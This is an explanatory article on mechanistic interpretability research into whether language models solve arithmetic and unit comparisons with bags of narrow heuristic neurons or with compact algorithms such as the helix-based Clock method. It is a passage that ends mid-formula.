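# Bag-of-heuristics accounts of how language models solve reasoning tasks

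## Heuristics, algorithms and search in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Large models can do arithmetic, follow a board game from a list of moves and answer questions that require two facts. Nobody programs the methods they use. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions improve, and people have to work out afterwards what those numbers compute. According to bag-of-heuristics accounts, for many such tasks the network has a large collection of narrow rules whose contributions add up to the answer, and no general procedure.

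*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. A model could produce the correct answer, 158, in at least three ways.

The network might have memorized that 226 - 68 = 158 if the equation appeared often enough in its training text, just as most adults have memorized 7 × 8. There are about half a million subtractions with both numbers between 0 and 1,000 and no negative result, so a complete table would be large, but a network with billions of parameters could plausibly store it.

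The model could run a procedure. The school method for subtraction works from right to left. In the ones column, 6 minus 8 needs a borrow, and 16 - 8 leaves 8. The tens column then needs a borrow too, and 11 - 6 leaves 5. The hundreds column leaves 1. The same few instructions work for any pair of numbers.

Or the model could add up partial cues. Suppose one rule gives a point to every number between 150 and 180, another to even numbers (since 226 and 68 are both even), another to numbers that end in 8, and another to numbers between 140 and 160. Only 158 gets all four points, while near misses such as 156 and 168 get three. None of these rules performs subtraction. A cue like "the first number is even" is weaker still, since it is useless until combined with a matching cue about 68. The models that Nikankin and colleagues analysed seem to answer the prompt in roughly this way.

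The output alone is not enough to tell which of these is happening, because all of them give 158. Mistakes are limited evidence too, because a pupil who forgets the first borrow gets 168, and a bag of cues without the rule for 140 to 160 can also give 168. Researchers therefore try to look inside the model.

### From text to a score for every token

A network handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in some models, whole numbers. Llama3-8B, one of the models in the arithmetic study, has a single token for every number from 0 to 1,000, so the example prompt is four tokens long: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. Training adjusts the network's weights on real text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A base model has had only this training, with no instructions or rewards.

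Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token starts out as a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total at each token position as the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. It is just a sum:

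residual stream after the last layer = starting vector + (attention output + MLP output) of every layer

The two terms in the bracket are the contributions of the attention heads and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. The starting vector at the equals sign of "226 - 68 =" encodes only that the token is an equals sign, so heads have to bring in information from earlier positions before an answer can be produced there. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its units are called neurons. Each neuron compares the current vector with a pattern fixed in its weights, and the better the match, the higher its activation. It then adds a second fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes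 the incoming weights as pattern detectors. A neuron could therefore hold a rule such as "if the result lies between 150 and 180, favour those numbers".

At the last position, a final matrix turns the finished vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Raising a token's logit by one therefore makes it about 2.7 times as probable relative to the other tokens. If the points in the cue example were logits, 158 would be about 2.7 times as probable as 168.

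Because the last matrix is linear, the logit of 158 splits exactly into contributions from individual heads and neurons, leaving aside a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as constant. This split is convenient for analysis, but it holds for every transformer, even one that performs column subtraction flawlessly. The split alone is therefore not evidence for a bag of heuristics. The claim has to be that the terms of the sum are narrow rules, each tied to its own pattern, with no procedure organising them.

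A forward pass is one run from the input text to the probabilities for the next token, and it goes through each layer once. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) uses the same 96 layers for a four-token sum as for the last line of a long proof. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, information therefore travels at most L steps in a pass through L layers, and a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper. The model gets more serial steps only by writing a token and taking it back as input. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) states the limit formally. In a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a very parallel computation can handle in a constant number of stages. Many simple step-by-step problems lie outside that class if a widely held but unproven conjecture is true.

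None of this settles how a model solves 226 - 68. A few dozen layers are enough to work through three columns by the school method, but not a thousand columns strictly one after another. The limit matters for long chains of dependent steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, treats depth as the main bottleneck for whatever a model works out without writing it down.

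### How researchers look inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position to pick the answer to an arithmetic prompt from 1,000 candidates. If a probe succeeds, the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. A flexible enough probe may also learn the task itself, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on scrambled labels.

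The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final matrix to the vector from a middle layer to show which tokens would rank highest if the network stopped there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a twelve-layer model with the input A B C A B, where C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. Middle layers may well store information in a format that the final matrix does not fit, so a blank reading is weak evidence that the information is absent. A clear reading, like a successful probe, shows only a correlation.

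To learn what causes a model's answer, researchers have to change part of its computation. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and save its activations. Then they run it on "226 - 68 =" and replace the activation of a single head, layer or neuron with the saved one. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, that component carries information the answer depends on.

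Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers remove a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and measure how much performance drops. Setting it to zero can push the network into states that it never enters in normal use, so some of the drop may be an artefact. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate for its absence.

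Both techniques are used to find a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the behaviour on one task. Barez and colleagues distinguish two tests of a circuit. It is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour stays mostly intact when everything else is ablated. They recommend comparing each result with the result for random sets of components of the same size. Passing these tests is causal evidence for the circuit, but only on the kind of prompt the researchers tested.

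Even good causal evidence mostly shows where a computation happens. To call a neuron a heuristic, a researcher has to look at what activates it and describe the pattern, and many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated patterns. Most of the interpretation, and much of the disagreement, comes in moving from "this neuron matters" to "this neuron is the rule for even numbers".

### The terms, and where they blur

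Memorisation means storing individual input-output pairs from training. A memorised pair doesn't help with other inputs, in the same way that knowing a friend's phone number by heart doesn't help someone work out anybody else's.

An algorithm is a procedure that can be described briefly and gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. For example, you can find any name in any alphabetical list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating with the half that remains.

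A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours certain outputs, without carrying out the whole correct procedure. For example, a person might take an umbrella because the sky is dark. In a bag of heuristics, many such rules act in no fixed order and their contributions add up, much as people guess a stranger's age from hair, posture and clothes together.

Search means generating several candidates, evaluating them and choosing among them. A crossword solver searches by considering "otter", "offer" and "other" and keeping the one that fits the crossing letters. Planning means deciding on a later step before taking the earlier ones, and using it to shape them. A person telling a joke plans by arranging the story around the punchline. Planning doesn't have to involve search, since the teller may know the joke by heart.

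In goal-directed search, a system judges candidates by how well they would bring about an outcome that it represents. For example, a traveller might compare three routes by whether each would reach the station before the train leaves. Unlike the crossword solver, who only checks a word against letters already on the page, the traveller has to predict what would happen on each route.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "neural algorithms" for whatever a network's parameters implement, so by their definition a bag of heuristics is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues use the narrower sense, but they place their finding "somewhere in the middle" between algorithm and memorisation, and describe the heuristics as memorised rules. They also concede that they defined the types of heuristic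 themselves, from patterns that people can recognise.

A deeper difficulty with requiring a "short description" is that somebody has to find it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 gives 2) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and until then the model's activations could easily have passed for a collection of unrelated patterns. A verdict of "bag of heuristics" may therefore mean either that no compact procedure exists or that nobody has found it, and the experiments do not always distinguish these cases.

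Search is also hard to separate from algorithms and heuristics. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through tree diagrams. It works backwards from the target, one level of the tree per layer, and when that is not enough, a rule that looks one step ahead partly compensates. There is some justification for calling this method an algorithm, a heuristic or a search.

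### Why the mechanism matters

If enough narrow rules, suitably combined, suffice for good prediction, a system could predict text better than any person does without containing anything that pursues a goal. If prediction at that level requires search, the network must contain machinery for generating and comparing options, and some of that machinery might compare them by their effects on the world. But the network could also search only for the most likely next word. Three-digit subtraction provides only indirect evidence here. It doesn't require search, so finding that models do it with heuristics bears on how much heuristics can achieve, but leaves open what happens on tasks that heuristics can't solve.

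## How heuristic neurons answer arithmetic prompts

Nikankin and colleagues analysed four base models: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, both from 2024, and the older and weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt, such as "226 - 68 =", has one of the four basic operators between two numbers from 0 to 300. They dropped every prompt whose answer takes more than one token, so the model has to produce the whole number in a single forward pass. Division is whole-number division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11.

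The models' arithmetic accuracy varies widely. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions and 84% of multiplications right, while Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Llama3-8B.

### Finding the neurons

The search starts with activation patching on 100 prompts per operator, all of which the model answers correctly. When the researchers patch a component from "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =", they score it by

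effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. Both terms are relative changes, so a component can score highly while the model still answers 158. If 38 rises from 0.1% to 1.1% and 158 falls from 90% to 60%, the first term is 10 and the second only 0.5.

By this measure, most MLPs are important but very few attention heads are. Three heads in Llama3-8B are important for all four operators. They copy information to the equals sign, one from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads, and multiplication needs 20. The first MLP computes some of a number's properties at the number's token, so the information the heads later copy already includes them. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers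 above 100 and another to numbers ending in 8.

To check that these components are enough, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of all the others with their averages over all arithmetic prompts. They divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. Writing N for this ratio, they computed

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing))

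where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. N is 1 for the whole model on any prompt that it answers correctly. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average, with the lowest value, 0.90, for multiplication.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This figure measures faithfulness rather than accuracy. It is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, rescaled so that the model scores 0 when every component is averaged and 1 when it is intact. For example, if the ratio is 0.6 with every component averaged and 1 in the intact model, a faithfulness of 0.96 means that the circuit alone gives a ratio of 0.984. If the highest logit is 20, the right answer's logit is then about 0.3 lower, and the model outputs a different answer.

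Linear probes could recover the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. In those layers the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so the answer probably first appears in the MLPs.

The researchers then patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time, and few had much effect. Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each later layer, about 1.5% of the layer, was enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons for two different operators overlap by 54% on average (neurons in both sets as a share of neurons in either), so the researchers treat each operator as having its own circuit.

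### What a single neuron adds

The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. In a simple MLP, aᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ), where x is the layer's input vector, kᵢ holds the neuron's incoming weights, and σ is a function that mostly suppresses negative values. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 to read kᵢ as a key and vᵢ as a value, as in a lookup table. Many keys match at once in an MLP, so the layer adds up their values, weighted by how strongly each key matches, instead of returning a single value as an ordinary table would.

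Llama3 has a slightly different kind of MLP. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, measures how well the input matches each set, and multiplies the two results, so one neuron can require two conditions at once.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, to find out what the neuron responds to. A neuron that activates when the first number is even produces stripes. One that activates when the difference falls within a certain range produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same difference, such as 226 - 68 and 227 - 69, lie along a diagonal. They then applied the logit lens to the neuron's value vector to find out which output tokens it promotes.

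Some neurons, called direct heuristics, depend on both numbers, and their value vectors favour the right answers for the prompts that activate them. Others depend on only one number and often favour no relevant answers. Nikankin and colleagues call these indirect heuristics and think that later layers use their output.

Looking through the grids by eye, the researchers settled on five types of heuristic. The examples are all from Llama3-8B.

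| Type | Condition | Example neuron | Numbers it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Layer 31, neuron 9208 (addition): results around 250 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Layer 29, neuron 1647 (subtraction): results divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Pattern | The digits of an operand or the result fit a template | Layer 31, neuron 2919 (addition): results with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
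| Identical operands | Both numbers are equal | Layer 30, neuron 8806 (subtraction) | 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Layer 24, neuron 9306: results 1, 2, 7 and 8 | 8 |

An automatic test then compares every important neuron with every heuristic. For the heuristic "the result lies between 150 and 180", which about 4,200 of the roughly 45,000 subtractions in the study satisfy, the test takes the 4,200 prompts on which the neuron scores highest and counts how many have a result in that range. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron counts as an instance of the heuristic. For an indirect heuristic, the score is the neuron's activation. For a direct one, it is the activation multiplied by the logit that the value vector gives to the right answer, so the neuron has to respond to the right prompts and also favour the right numbers.

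Llama3-8B has 3,200 top neurons for each operator (200 in each of 16 layers), and 91% of them matched at least one heuristic with a score threshold of 0.6. The researchers chose this threshold after estimating by hand how many false matches and misses each option produced. How demanding it is depends on the heuristic. For results between 150 and 180, a neuron with random activations would score only about 0.09. But more than half of the subtractions have a second number of 100 or less, and for that heuristic a random neuron would score about 0.56. The 91% would be more informative if compared with the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same test.

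### From 226 and 68 to 158

In the example prompt, the first-layer neuron for numbers above 100 should be active at the token 226, and the one for numbers ending in 8 should be active at 68. Attention heads in layers 15 and 16 copy information about both numbers to the equals sign.

In a subtraction prompt whose answer is 158, neuron 360 in layer 16 responds to the second number because it ends in 8. This heuristic is indirect, because the numbers its value vector promotes most are 369, 271 and 761, which are unrelated to the answer. The prompt also fits the heuristic for an even first number. In layer 24, neuron 12439 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Neuron 1647 should not activate, because 158 is not divisible by 8, and neither should neuron 8806, because the two numbers in the prompt differ.

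Neuron 12439 can respond to the result before the model has worked it out because a rough estimate is enough. If the residual stream contains the approximate size of both numbers, a weighted sum gives their approximate difference. One of the neuron's two sets of weights could give a positive value when the difference is above 150, and the other when it is below 180, so that their product is clearly positive only between the two. Nikankin and colleagues did not trace the neuron's inputs in this way, but something like it has to happen. A result-range neuron therefore does a kind of subtraction, but too coarsely to identify a single number.

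The same neuron also raises the logits of 156 and 170, but no single neuron has to favour 158 over nearby numbers by much. If 20 neurons each raised the logit of 158 by 0.2 more than that of 156, the total difference would be 4, making 158 about 55 times as probable as 156.

### Removing the heuristics

If the labels describe what the neurons do, removing all the neurons with one label should mostly lower accuracy on the prompts that fit that label. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that don't, and set the activations of the matching neurons to zero. For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the prompts that fit. On those prompts, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

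The model still answered about two-thirds of prompts correctly after losing all its neurons for a heuristic that applied to the prompt. The researchers give two reasons. Each prompt fits several unrelated heuristics, and the others still make the right answer more likely. Some neurons also stay inactive on prompts that their label covers.

In a second experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply to a prompt, given its two numbers and its true answer, and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons at random from heuristics that don't apply to the prompt. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

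This is the best evidence in the study because someone who knows only the labels can predict which few neurons the model needs for a particular sum. The control also shows that the damage doesn't come simply from removing important arithmetic neurons.

### Wrong answers

A bag of heuristics could fail on a prompt because too few heuristics cover it, or because those that do don't favour the right answer strongly enough. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

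The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The researchers then added up how much the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer, taking into account each neuron's activation and what its value vector promotes. This total was slightly higher for correctly answered prompts.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that models fail mainly because the right answer has weak support. A slight difference in averages between two groups of 50 prompts is weak evidence for this. The total also omits support for wrong answers. A model outputs the token with the highest logit, so the right answer can have strong support and still lose to a wrong one with more. A better test would compare the support for the right answer with the support for the number the model gave instead. It would also show whether the heuristics predict the model's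 particular mistakes. Success at this would be hard to explain if the heuristics were only a by-product of some other method.

### How the heuristics develop in training

A model might first learn one way to do arithmetic and later replace it with another. Pythia-6.9B can be used to check this because its developers published copies of it from throughout training. Nikankin and colleagues examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Step 23,000 was the first at which they considered its arithmetic good.

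The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. At each checkpoint, some neurons already had their final label, while others had labels they later lost. The neurons that kept their labels accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average, so the heuristics that disappeared had been less important. Removing the neurons that matched a prompt destroyed accuracy at every checkpoint. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues say this makes a separate, algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

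Pythia offers limited support for that conclusion, because even the fully trained model gets only 4% of subtractions right. Division is its best operation, at 75%, but about half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The checkpoints show how heuristics develop in a model that never becomes good at arithmetic. Llama3-8B, which does, may have gone through a change during training that Pythia never reached.

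### Do the heuristics rule out an algorithm?

The experiments show that Llama3-8B depends on neurons with narrow, describable patterns. The further claim, that it has no algorithm, is harder to support.

The researchers adjusted their hand-made categories to fit what they saw. Their modulo heuristics cover division by 11, 13 and 15 but not by 12 or 14, because no neurons matched those two. Somebody who looks for ranges and remainders will find them, even if the neurons are also parts of something more orderly. The researchers also found the circuit using only sums that the model gets right, so for Pythia and GPT-J it describes a minority of cases.

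The removal experiments are also consistent with the model using an exact algorithm. A model could compute 158 by some exact method and then convert the result into logits with one set of neurons for numbers between 150 and 180, another for even numbers, and so on. Removing those neurons would ruin the answer just as thoroughly. The answer could not be recovered with linear probes before layer 16, which is evidence against this explanation, but the probes would also fail if the answer were in a format that they cannot linearly separate into 1,000 classes.

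Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, interpret the same kind of neuron as more orderly. They looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in a single place (ones, tens or hundreds). In one test, they gave the model 347 + 231 and replaced the activations of its ones-digit neurons with those from 261 + 512. If the model handles each place separately, it should now answer 573, with the 57 from the first sum, 578, and the 3 from the second, 773.

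In Llama3-8B, replacing the hundreds-digit neurons raised the average probability of the predicted mixture from 0.23% to 45.79%. The model gave the mixture as its answer in 68.5% of additions when the hundreds-digit neurons were replaced, 51% for the ones and 33% for the tens. The figures were lower in Llama3-70B, at 33.5%, 24% and 15%. Together, these groups contain about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama3-8B.

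Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are parts of these digit circuits. In the ones group, they found a neuron for even results, which can be identified from the last digit alone. In the hundreds group, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999. They base this on an informal look at the highest-scoring neurons, and not every heuristic can be tied to a single digit. For example, whether a three-digit number is divisible by 8 depends on all of its digits.

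The digit circuits are also an incomplete algorithm. The main experiments use only sums without carries. When the researchers transplanted ones-digit activations from a sum with a carry, the ones digit changed, but the tens digit usually did not increase. Some other part of the network must handle carrying, and the researchers did not identify it. Computing 226 - 68 requires that missing part, because subtracting each column separately, without borrowing, gives 268 instead of 158.

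The tokeniser also matters. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people learn at school depend on splitting numbers into digits, which is harder for a model that reads 226 as a single token. Models with a token for each digit might work differently. In one such model, Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds group at the equals sign, a smaller tens group in just a few layers, and no ones group. At the equals sign, such a model has to produce only the first digit of the answer, and it can produce the rest in later passes. This makes each step easier, so a mechanism found in Llama3 may not apply to it.

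In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more compact structure in Llama-3.1-8B, consisting of 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons form clusters, each of which tracks the sum around a cycle of fixed length, such as 2, 5 or 10. The rival claim that models add with a compact procedure, the Clock algorithm, is also based on periodic features like these. Which neurons count as important depends partly on the method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used a search that needs less compute and recovered 17 of the 28 for addition.

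Nikankin and colleagues make a reasonable case that Llama3-8B neither uses the arithmetic method taught in school nor simply looks up whole equations. Their evidence is weaker against the possibility that the model uses an organised method whose parts look like heuristics when examined one neuron at a time.

### The same sums as code and word problems

A rule that worked only for the exact layout "226 - 68 =" would be very shallow. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether heuristic neurons also matter when the same calculation appears as Python code or a word problem. The study used three base Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

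Accuracy varies widely with the prompt's format. Llama3-8B gets 75% of multiplications right when they are written as plain equations, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. The smallest model gets 21% right as equations and 73% as code.

Many of the important neurons are the same across the three formats. Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format and identified the shared neurons, those near the top of all three lists. The overlap was greatest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and declined as they added less important ones. In Llama3-8B, they replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the later layers with their averages, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers alone. For addition and subtraction, lists of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to recover nearly full faithfulness. Averaging only the shared neurons made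 faithfulness drop rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

A model can solve an arithmetic problem in one format and get it wrong in another. In such cases, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the wrong multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

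Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The results fit this inference, but the repair doesn't locate the original fault. It copies activations from a successful run into neurons in the layers that produce the answer, so it supplies most of the finished answer. The fault could be anywhere before those layers, for instance in the attention heads that have to find the two numbers in a paragraph of text.

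The heuristic labels vary more across prompt formats than the set of neurons does. On average, 31% of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B had exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, ranging from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. Naganna and colleagues got only 1 to 5% when they shuffled the labels, and the partial overlap was considerable. But a neuron labeled as a range heuristic in an equation may be labeled as both a range and a pattern heuristic in code. For some operators, the labels also covered fewer of the neurons than in the original study, with 594 of the 784 shared neurons labeled for addition and 424 of 768 for division.

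The heuristics respond to properties of the numbers and the operation, largely regardless of the surrounding text, so they are more general than the word "heuristic" implies. These results don't help decide whether the model uses heuristics or an algorithm, since a model with an algorithm for addition would presumably use it in all three formats too.

### Comparing quantities with units

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that language models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m mostly by weighing two cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. A person would convert both to the same unit. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are newer than the models in the arithmetic studies.

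The correct answer depends on a quantity that they call the margin. For a first quantity with number r₁ and unit size s₁, and a second with r₂ and s₂,

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is about 1.96 (using base-10 logarithms) and the unit part is −2, so the margin is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

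Sasaki and colleagues also give a formal definition of a heuristic. If g is the correct rule for comparing two quantities, a simple rule f is a heuristic when there is at least one pair for which f and g disagree. "The larger number wins" is a heuristic, because it fails for 110 cm and 1.2 m. A heuristic aggregation is a weighted sum of such cues:

A(q₁, q₂) = w₁c₁(q₁, q₂) + w₂c₂(q₁, q₂) + … + wₘcₘ(q₁, q₂)

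This definition of "heuristic" is clearer than most, but it has the odd consequence that a weighted sum of heuristics can be an algorithm. The number difference and the unit difference are each heuristics, but adding them with equal weights gives exactly the margin, which is the correct rule. Evidence for a bag of heuristics therefore has to show that the model combines its cues in a way that falls short of the correct one.

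Lower accuracy on close comparisons doesn't show this. All the models became less accurate as the margin approached zero, but a model that converted the units properly with a little noise would too.

The better evidence comes from predicting how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear formulas to these preferences and measured how much of the variation each explained on new examples. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, a formula that used the margin explained 69% of the variation, while one that used only the signs of the two differences explained 82%. On close comparisons, with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, the margin explained 2% and the signs 76%. Some of that contrast is expected because the margin hardly varies among close comparisons. But a formula that used the exact sizes of the two differences, with a free weight for each, still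 explained only 6%.

The model seems to respond to which number is larger and which unit is larger, and much less to the size of either difference. This accounts for its mistakes when the two quantities are close. A rule that uses only the direction of each difference gives the same answer whether it compares 110 cm or 130 cm with 1.2 m, so it must get one of them wrong.

The researchers also trained a method to find one part of the residual stream that carries the number difference and another that carries the unit difference. They replaced each part with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. This worked better than the same procedure with the two lengths on a common scale, which a model that converts units would need. The predicted answer came from adding the two differences exactly, so the result supports the claim that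 the model compares numbers and units separately, but not the claim that it combines the two comparisons crudely.

Sasaki and colleagues say that their account doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism. It also applies only to models that answer immediately. In the examples they looked at from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the model often converted the units explicitly and correctly, though on easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was obviously larger.

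## Number helices and the case that addition is an algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add with one compact procedure. In their account, a model represents each number as a position on several circles and adds by rotating those positions. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristic neurons, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama3-8B that Nikankin and colleagues also studied. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how to describe the same models.

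The test set was all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Pythia's score is far above the 30% that Nikankin and colleagues measured, but their test used numbers up to 300, and Kantamneni and Tegmark told the model to output only a number.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream vectors after the first layer. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths. Among the short waves, the strongest repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For the numbers from 0 to 99, they found a direction along which the vectors move steadily as the number grows. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

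Their formula for the vector of a number a is

helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values: the number itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles. The matrix C, which is the same for every number, turns these values into a vector as long as the residual stream. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The Fourier analysis is sensitive to how many numbers it includes, and the wave of period 2 disappears when it uses 361 numbers instead of 360. The case for the helix therefore depends on causal tests.

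To test whether the model uses the helix, they patched the first number's vector. For example, they might run the model on "21 + 59 =", replace the vector at 21 with the one for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. They patched in the full vector, the helix's approximation of it, and an approximation from principal component analysis (PCA) that keeps the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the average rise for GPT-J at the layer with the largest effect.

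| Task | Full vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix retains 86% of the full effect. Its advantage over PCA is only modest evidence for the helix, because PCA picks directions without regard to whether they matter for addition. It is more convincing that a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, and that one fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the rest.

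The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the simple equation. In the equation, the model only has to repeat the number, yet the helix gives just 68% of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the vectors probably contain further structure that the model uses for other tasks.

### Adding by turning dials

On a circle of period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum, and full turns drop out. For 36 + 59:

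| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The model could get 95 from the circle of period 100 alone if it could read the angle precisely, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle. They are 36° apart on the circle of period 10 and 180° apart on the circle of period 2, so the shorter periods separate numbers that are too close together on the longest one. The number 195 has the same angle as 95 on all four circles but differs from it along the straight part of the helix.

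Adding along a straight line would be simpler, but it needs great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and added positions on it. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method got fewer than 20% of the sums right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

They call the procedure the Clock algorithm and divide it into four steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0:

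1. The model represents each number as a helix at the number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with some help from attention heads, produce the helix of the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Patching supports this division of labour. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Of these 20 heads, 11 mainly carry the helices of the two numbers, five carry the helix of the sum, and four carry a mixture. Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' effect.

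The researchers also went down to single neurons. They kept the 4,587 most important ones, about 1% of the total, and modelled the input to each as

input = Σₜ [ cₜ · t + Σ_T c_T,ₜ · cos(2π(t − d_T,ₜ)/T) ]

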